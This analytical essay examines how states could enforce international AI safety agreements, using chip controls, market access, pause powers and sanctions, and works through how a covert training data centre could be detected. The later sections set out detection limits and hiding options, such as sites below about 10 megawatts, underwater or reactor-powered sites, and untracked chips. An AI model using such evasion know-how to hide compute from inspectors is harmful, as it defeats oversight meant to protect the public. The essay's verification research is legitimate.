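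Money laundering is a closer comparison because money, like software, crosses borders easily. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, judges whether governments have adequate laws and apply them. It cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of countries on its lists. In June 2000 it named 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, including Israel, Russia and the Philippines. Israel passed a law against money laundering within two months. Russia did so in August 2001, and the Philippines on 29 September 2001, one day before the deadline for tougher measures.

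The FATF has been gentler with large countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade on identifying who really owns American companies, but the FATF did not put the country on a list. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to.

In both industries, the United States and Europe did most of the excluding, and the changes they demanded were a small burden compared with losing access to American airports or banks. An AI agreement led by the United States would have the same advantage over most countries, but an agreement meant to restrain the United States would lack it.

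### What members of a chip club get and give up

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries, and work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

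A country with no leading AI company would give up little at first. It would have to police its data centres and stop re-exporting chips, and in return might get cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe thinks the recipients should lead in designing these benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The United States would give up more, because it would have to share the gains from its lead and let other members check how it regulates its companies. The US government currently rejects such international control.

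Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor whether each country regulated its largest training runs properly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record it in a registry. They would then track changes of ownership and audit chips at random, and later build in features that help show how owners use the chips.

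Both proposals depend on a few suppliers. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and that TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. So states such as the Netherlands and Taiwan are pivotal. They could reasonably ask for a vote on who receives chips, and O'Keefe expects them to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members.

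The United States has tried to ration chips by country without giving other countries a vote. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the "AI diffusion rule" that President Biden's administration published in its last days. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on one of them, a group of 18 close allies. That group left out 17 of the European Union's 27 countries, including Poland, which protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, in favour of deals with individual countries. Governments that had planned around the rule had to bargain again, which is a good reason to want the terms in a treaty.

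Access to American technology can still bring unlikely partners together. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) recounts that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But the framework promised them business, and they might have hesitated if it had involved inspectors.

### The power to pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, rely more on stopping a dangerous project directly. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, any developer that exceeded a compute threshold would face audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

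The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review set such a threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP and thinks this would let governments concentrate on five to ten very large companies. At the low end, the institutes would have to audit many developers whose models pose little danger.

The power to pause would also be only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Weak tests would stop nearly every model above the threshold if developers had to prove their models safe, but very few if the institutes had to prove them dangerous. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI model enables people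 without training to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would take time and need careful safeguards.

National institutes cannot order a pause today. The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the developers (Accascina, 2026, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*). Their governments would have to pass laws giving the institutes this power, and then obey an international network when it objected to a favoured national company.

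Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days and that the government's letter had not explained its security concern in detail. He wants Congress to create a review agency with proper emergency powers. Under his proposal, that agency and its allied counterparts could eventually recognise each other's findings. This would be a more realistic start than asking Washington to take orders from a network, but allies would have no say in American decisions.

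### Middle powers and their markets

In an October article for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers should act without waiting for the United States or China. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make meeting safety requirements a condition of access to their combined markets. Companies would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, report incidents to one another, and agree on limits for the most advanced AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

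The European Union already has many of the laws needed. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or take a model off the market. Other middle powers could copy these rules more easily than they could write their own. A more limited version would rely only on government purchasing, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favours binding agreements to buy AI jointly.

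LaForge and Orr also want an international agency, as do the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control in September. Accascina proposes modeling one on the IAEA, with technical staff who could examine the laboratories' work and report to countries that could never test a frontier model alone. He thinks the UN has concentrated on how people use AI and has no presence where companies build it. IPS Journal points out that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and recommends that they decide what a new AI body must do before arguing about its form.

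They have not yet decided who would enforce its findings. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. It also says that the division between writing rules, checking compliance and enforcing them is unsettled. The proposals divide these tasks roughly as follows.

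| Proposal | Who verifies | Who judges | Who punishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Organization | National regulators check companies, and the organisation checks the regulators | The organisation, by granting or withdrawing certificates | Members, by refusing trade |
| Chips for Peace | International experts, other members and national intelligence services | The members | The members, by expulsion and the loss of chips and software |
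| Secure Chips Agreement | The International AI Agency | The agency, by certifying countries | Supplier states, by refusing chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Auditors, under the safety institutes | The safety institutes | The institutes order a pause, which the home government would have to enforce |
| Conditional market access | Independent auditors and testers | The participating governments | The same governments, by closing their markets |
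| UN agency on the IAEA model | The agency's own staff | The agency's board could report a violation, as the IAEA's did over Iran | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes it |

Only the last of these depends on the Security Council, where a veto could block it. Under the others, each government would still have to decide whether to give up valuable trade if the violator were a large customer.

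### How large must the market be?

The share of a company's sales that a coalition needs to control depends on what it asks for. Take a company that releases one major model a year and would lose a share *s* of its revenue if the coalition shut it out for that year. If testing delays the release everywhere by *m* months, the company loses at most *m*/12 of its annual revenue, so complying is cheaper when *s* is greater than *m*/12. A coalition with about 8 percent of the company's sales could therefore get a one-month delay, but it would need 25 percent for three months and 50 percent for six. These figures overstate the cost of waiting, because the company could keep selling its previous model. They also leave out the customers it might lose to a competitor that did not wait.

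Based on International Monetary Fund estimates, the countries that LaForge and Orr name had a combined GDP of about $34 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the United States. They probably account for a smaller share of AI spending, but by this arithmetic they could still insist on a few months of testing if they acted together.

A single country can win smaller changes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI added age checks and clearer information about privacy, and the service returned within a month. But OpenAI gave up very little by making these changes. If a company or its government believed the next model would bring a decisive military or commercial advantage, it would not give up that model to keep access to any foreign market.

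A rule on what companies may sell can also take effect too late. Biometric Update notes that this summer's serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and contains its models, and the coalition's auditors would need to work inside American laboratories. If a company could comply just by delaying release in member countries, it could continue the dangerous work at home.

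### Whether exclusion can restrain the United States or China

Most Chinese developers earn their money in China, so losing European or Brazilian customers would hurt them less than it would hurt American companies. Some also release models that anyone can download. A coalition could forbid businesses to use these models but could hardly stop people from downloading them. Chips offer more leverage, but the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them, so they have less left to withhold. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. If it succeeds, the threat of exclusion will be much weaker.

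The United States is in theory more exposed to a chip embargo, because American companies depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are best placed to impose an embargo, are also among the countries least able to risk a dispute with the United States. Taiwan relies on American help to deter an invasion, and ASML's most advanced machines need a light source from its factory in San Diego. American developers also already have very large numbers of chips, which they could keep using under an embargo, though it would slow their expansion.

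China could also offer excluded countries an alternative. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to ASPI's *Whose rules for AI?* (2026). The Australian think tank considers China's claim to be a more inclusive leader on AI increasingly persuasive, as American policy looks more transactional. If the Shanghai body set its own standards and China supplied chips to countries that met them, those countries would lose much less by refusing a Western certificate.

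The Toda Peace Institute points out that a coalition of democracies would also lack visibility into the places where the risks are. Its members could inspect one another thoroughly and still learn nothing about a laboratory in Shanghai. The institute adds that states are less likely to see rules as legitimate if they had no part in shaping them. In an August 2026 Just Security article on Canada's AI strategy, Martin and Kelly argue that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk in any case. They think the risk calls for a comprehensive treaty, which they expect to be very hard to get.

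That seems right about stopping a determined American or Chinese project, but it is too pessimistic about routine testing, since companies that want foreign customers already adapt to foreign rules. Some Canadian experts still want to try a coalition of middle powers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting in Ottawa where participants feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

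### What retaliation could cost

Even a large market can lose a dispute of this kind, as the European Union did in 2012. It had required foreign airlines to pay for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. This opposition cost Europe more than the rule cost American and Chinese airlines, and in November that year the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

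Washington has made similar threats over technology. In August 2025 President Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations that discriminated against American companies could face higher tariffs and restrictions on buying American chips. In June that year, Canada had dropped its digital services tax two days after he broke off trade talks over it. IPS Journal blames the unravelling of the global minimum corporate tax on his withdrawal of the United States from the deal. Governments that required audits of American AI companies would have to expect the same pressure.

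Restricting access to AI models could hurt them even more. A June 2026 Commerce Department order cut off foreign users of two leading models without consulting their governments, and Accascina reports that Washington then restored access to Anthropic's most capable model for about a hundred American institutions. A foreign hospital or bank that depended on such a model would be in trouble within days. A coalition that threatened to close its markets would need to be confident that it could manage if the Americans left first.

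China has also retaliated by withholding supplies. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. Four days later China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and several carmakers ran short of simple, cheap chips. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks. Although the Netherlands could block China's access to the most advanced chip-making machines, it could not easily endure a shortage of ordinary parts.

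A coalition could reduce these risks by promising to share losses, so that Germany and India would help compensate the Netherlands for lost exports. Members would have to arrange this themselves because the UN Charter doesn't guarantee compensation.

### Sharing benefits without spreading the capability

Poorer countries will want something useful in return for accepting the rules. But O'Keefe warns that a member could collect chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

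The safest benefits for the supplier are those it can withdraw. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but chips in the recipient's territory are harder to recover, and copied weights are almost impossible to recover. Cash is also relatively safe, because the recipient cannot use it to train a model unless somebody sells it chips. However, recipients can rely least on benefits that the supplier can withdraw. After the shutdown of June 2026, a government might reasonably prefer a weaker model it can keep, such as one of the free models it can download from Chinese companies, to a stronger one that Washington can switch off without warning.

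Joint ownership might satisfy both sides. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in secure facilities, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for countries to build advanced AI together. The partners could run the finished model from several countries and require more than one government's consent to cut a member off. That would make access more dependable without giving each member its own copy of the weights. But the partners would be building the kind of system that enforcement is supposed to control, and a country outside the project would have no more reason to trust it than to trust an American one.

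## The cases compared and applied to a covert AI project

Governments joined enforcement most widely when they agreed that the target was dangerous and knew roughly how far the action would go. The table compares the main cases on the eight conditions. Each entry summarizes a long history in a few words, and some are open to dispute.

| Condition | Kuwait 1990–91 | Iraq 2003 | Libya 2011 | Gaza since 2025 | North Korea sanctions | Iran sanctions 2006–10 | Iran war 2026 |
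| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the threat | Strong | Split over urgency | Strong at first | Split over disarming Hamas | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Evidence | Visible occupation | Secret, partly false | Public threats, visible attacks | Facts little disputed | Nuclear tests | IAEA inspections | No imminent attack shown |
| Authorisation | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sanctions | Yes, for sanctions | No |
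| Limits on the task | Clear aim, loose text | Regime change | Loose, then stretched | Broad, with clashing caveats | Listed bans | Listed bans | Open-ended |
| Consultation | Wide | Narrow | Wide before, narrow after | Questions unanswered | China and Russia bargained | China and Russia bargained | Mainly Israel |
| Side payments | Large, mostly accepted | Large, refused by Turkey | Minor | Minor | Weaker text | Exemptions for Russia | None in public |
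| Exposure to retaliation | High for neighbours | High for Turkey | Low | High for troops | High for neighbours | Mostly lost trade | High |
| Same rule for the leaders | Yes | No | In principle | Hardly at issue | No | No | No |
| Who took part | Dozens of states | Few sent troops | NATO members and some Arab states | Three formal contributors | All bound, many lax | All bound, some went further | The United States and Israel |

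### Which conditions recur, and where the cases conflict

In the three cases with the widest support (Kuwait and the early sanctions on North Korea and Iran), states agreed on the threat and the task was limited. Neither was true of the two wars without clear authorisation, in 2003 and 2026. Authorisation is less useful for distinguishing the cases, because Libya and Gaza had it too. The conditions also tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from seven cases how much each one contributes.

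Kuwait is the only case in which the leading powers clearly followed the rule they were enforcing. The Security Council still voted unanimously for every round of sanctions on North Korea, so governments will enforce an unequal rule. But that rule rested on a treaty in which most states had accepted that five countries could keep nuclear weapons. No treaty gives American or Chinese companies a similar privilege over AI, and other governments would probably find the inequality harder to defend at home.

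Some conditions can substitute for others. The consent of the government whose territory or ship is involved can replace a mandate, as it did in Saudi Arabia in 1990 and does under the ship-boarding agreements. Dependence on a leading power can make up for a weak sense of threat, which helps explain Japan's $10 billion. A state that distrusts a broad mandate can write its own caveats. But a mandate did not make up for poor consultation in Gaza, and money did not make up for public opposition in Turkey.

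The cases give the most conflicting evidence on the effects of loose wording. Resolution 678 on Kuwait was at least as open-ended as Resolution 1973 on Libya, yet only the Libya resolution left a lasting grievance among states that had let it pass. This is probably because the 1991 coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, while the 2011 coalition continued until Gaddafi fell. A government reading a loosely worded draft cannot know how far the coalition will go.

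Exposure to retaliation also has mixed effects, since it deters states that could stay out of a conflict but may lead those that can't to join enforcement. Fear of Iran kept European ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, but the Gulf monarchies paid the most toward the 1991 war because Iraq already threatened them. Good evidence doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since nobody doubted that North Korea had nuclear weapons when Russia shut down the panel that monitored the sanctions.

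### A simple test for joining

A rough inequality shows how these considerations might combine for one government. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. A state joins when

p × d × L + S > C + V

Here *p* is the probability the state gives to the threat being real, *d* is how much its joining raises the chance of success, and *L* is the loss that success would prevent. *S* stands for side payments, *C* for the material burden of joining, including retaliation, and *V* for the legal and domestic burden.

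In this example, three states have L = 1000, S = 0.5 and C = 1. V is 2 for each state without a mandate and 0.3 with one, so a mandate lowers the total burden of joining, C + V, from 3 to 1.3.

| State | p | d | Benefit of joining | Without a mandate (cost 3) | With a mandate (cost 1.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried but minor | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.5 | Refuses | Joins |
| Worried and pivotal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20.5 | Joins | Joins |
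| Sceptical and minor | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.51 | Refuses | Refuses |

The mandate changes a decision only when *p* × *d* lies between 0.0008 and 0.0025. A minor state with *d* = 0.01 falls in that range if it thinks the threat is between 8 and 25 percent likely to be real. Below that range the state refuses even with a mandate, and above it the state joins without one. This matches the impression from 2003 that a mandate matters most to undecided governments. A payment could have the same effect, since the first state would join without a mandate if *S* rose above 2.

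The pivotal state looks easy to recruit only if joining is assumed to harm it as much as the others, so that *C* is the same for each. But a target would aim its retaliation at the state whose help mattered most. If *C* for that state were 25 instead of 1, it would refuse to join even with a mandate.

The inequality also leaves out bargaining. The pivotal state gains so much from success that it would join without payment, but the leading powers may not know this, so it can hold out for a large one. If several governments hold out, the action may come too late.

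*d* also changes as other states decide. If a chip embargo needs three suppliers, the first to join achieves nothing unless the other two follow, while the third decides the outcome. The order in which a coalition approaches governments could therefore matter as much as what it offers them. Reputation also carries over from earlier actions, as when Iraq influenced the British parliament's vote on Syria ten years later. A mandate may raise *p* as well as lower *V* if Thompson is right that approval gives other governments information. The inequality also assumes that success only averts harm, but an attack could make joining worse than useless if it led the target to hurry or hide its work.

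### A hidden data centre in a third state

Suppose a state with no veto, and no permanent member protecting it, secretly trains a large model. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At that rate, the times to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's threshold for a ban) and 10²⁶ FLOP (the threshold Belfield uses) are as follows.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
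| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

(The 12 days given earlier for 1,000 chips assumed a faster, less precise format.)

The Council took 119 days to authorise force over Kuwait. In that time, a site with 1,000 chips could finish four training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 chips could finish 41. The Council acted much faster on Libya, authorising force 30 days after protests broke out in Benghazi on 15 February 2011 and only five days after the Arab League's request. Even so, a site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within five days. Everyone could also see the invasion of Kuwait and the protests in Libya, whereas a covert project might be half finished before anyone noticed it.

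The comparison is less alarming if the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10,000 chips would then need 289 days, longer than the Council took in the Kuwait case. That margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the 289 days would become 32 after two years.

### What states could be shown

Satellites are the best way to find a large site because its cooling equipment is hard to hide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a site can get before this method fails. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a building that size, since only 3 percent of American commercial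 buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. In the test behind that figure, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and they concede that intelligence agencies may do better. Their limit also applies only to sites that nobody had tried to hide. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

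*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility that such a site could be underwater. It might also not need the public grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

Sales records give a second line of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the team's own draft treaty, but admits that nobody knows.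 Even a single shipment can be large enough to matter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

A hidden project also needs people, who may talk. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's and Iran's secret nuclear work depended partly on intelligence and whistleblowers. The draft treaty would protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. According to a guess in MIRI's blog post, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, so inspectors might learn a lot by watching a few hundred people. But a project that copied known methods could manage without these researchers, and watching them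 becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that an illicit training run spread over many sites could stay secret. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But much of that effort would go into sites the host state has declared, which would not include a covert project.

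Satellite images make good evidence for a coalition because other governments can check them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis with public announcements about them, and found inconsistencies. Sceptical states could make similar comparisons without relying on American intelligence, although the images cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

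False alarms would be a serious problem in a search for small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. They calculate that as many as 30,000 could be above 1 megawatt, which is enough for 1,000 H100s. A method that flagged one in every hundred harmless sites could produce about 13 false alarms among sites above 10 megawatts, but 300 among those above 1 megawatt. With Iraq in mind, a coalition would want a second, independent source before it accused anyone.

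The sites that are easier to find therefore leave the coalition less time to act. The Council would have about a month to respond to a site with 1,000 chips, but satellites would probably miss it. A site with 10,000 chips is easier to find but could finish training in three days. The best solution is to make the hidden data centre itself the violation, as the draft treaty does for its members, so that a coalition can act before training starts. There would be plenty of time to do this for very large sites, since Epoch AI finds that data centres take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. A site a hundredth of that size could be set up much faster, perhaps in an existing factory.

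Evidence would also need to reach the right governments. Once the chips are inside the country, ASML and TSMC can do little, and the pivotal states become neighbours that sell it electricity, allies that could persuade it to admit inspectors, and states that could lend airfields. Distant states would mainly add votes and sanctions. Suppose an inspectors' report raised a minor state's belief in the threat from 5 to 10 percent. Under the inequality, that state would then join only if there was a mandate, so good evidence could have no effect while the Council debated.

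### Agreeing in advance

States could save time by authorising a response before they know whom it will target. The UN Security Council did something similar when it gave Iraq a deadline for leaving Kuwait. The deadline worked as a trigger because every government could see whether Iraq had left. But nobody outside a hidden data centre can see a training run pass 10²⁴ FLOP. A refusal to admit inspectors would be a better trigger than a compute threshold because it would be public.

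Even procedures agreed in advance can be slow. The draft treaty sets one deadline for the suspected state to explain itself and another for it to give access to the site. Together these add up to six days, enough time for 10,000 chips to finish two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The state must also approve the inspectors, though they come from lists agreed beforehand. Before access is granted, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, but someone could still send out a copy of the model through a cable.

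Controls built into chips could take effect faster than governments could respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to run, or having chips switch off after a set amount of computation. If new chips needed regular licence renewals, even smuggled ones would eventually stop working. The millions of chips already sold are a harder problem, because their owners would have to let someone add these controls, and a government planning a covert project would keep its chips away from anyone who might add them.

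In return for speed, members would give up the right to judge each case. A government that signed in 2027 might find in 2030 that it had already approved sanctions on a friendly country, on evidence it considered weak. Its parliament would have voted on a rule without knowing the target, although several countries require a vote on each deployment of troops. Members would also have agreed to be treated the same way themselves. MIRI's blog post calls the extreme version "verification at gunpoint", in which a state that could not prove its innocence would face the destruction of its AI infrastructure.

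Governments may also refuse to use such a power when the time comes, even if they agreed to it in advance. The African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, lets the organisation intervene in a member state without its consent to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to invoke that power if the government objected. Burundi objected, and the following month the heads of state decided not to send the troops.

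A more acceptable bargain would authorise in advance only the steps that a coalition can reverse. Members could agree that a refused inspection automatically halts chip deliveries, suspends licences and freezes payments to the operator, but that the use of force requires a new decision. If the suspicion was wrong, the coalition could lift these measures and pay compensation. Some runs just above 10²⁴ FLOP would finish before anyone stopped them, though these would probably not be catastrophic. The bargain would bind only its members. They could stop their own trade with an outsider at once, but would need the Council's permission to enter the building by force.

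### If the host is a permanent member

If the same data centre were in China or the United States, detection would be the first step to become harder. Both countries have large closed military sites, and China makes its own AI chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. In a discussion of how to restrict AI research under such a deal, a commenter objected that both could probably run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than anyone else, and could secretly defect.

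If foreign intelligence found the site, the host could block both an inspection under the draft treaty and any enforcement by the Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* recommends that AI institutions include some way to stop powerful states from shielding themselves, but those states would have to agree to it first. The permanent members accepted snapback, which kept them from vetoing the return of sanctions on Iran, because the rule applied to another country.

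States could still impose unofficial sanctions on a permanent member, but they would risk much greater losses. For the pivotal state with d = 0.2, suppose retaliation by the host raises *C* from 1 to 50. Without a mandate, it would join sanctions against a third state if it put the chance of a real threat above 1.25 percent. Against a permanent member, it would need to be nearly 26 percent sure, and more than that if its help were less effective against a much stronger target. The same government could thus enforce a rule against a small country and ignore a more dangerous breach by a large one. Using force against a permanent member would risk nuclear war, so few if any governments would offer their airfields.

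Other states could still publish what they knew, shelter whistleblowers and stop selling chips or equipment, and the host's own courts or legislature might act on what came out. Beyond that, they would have to rely on arrangements that the permanent member accepted before it broke the rules. Scher and colleagues mention two, mainly as ways to discourage withdrawal, but left them out of their draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters to shut them down permanently, or they could move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could seize it. Either would give smaller states some reassurance about the data centres they knew of, but a government planning to cheat would keep its best chips elsewhere.
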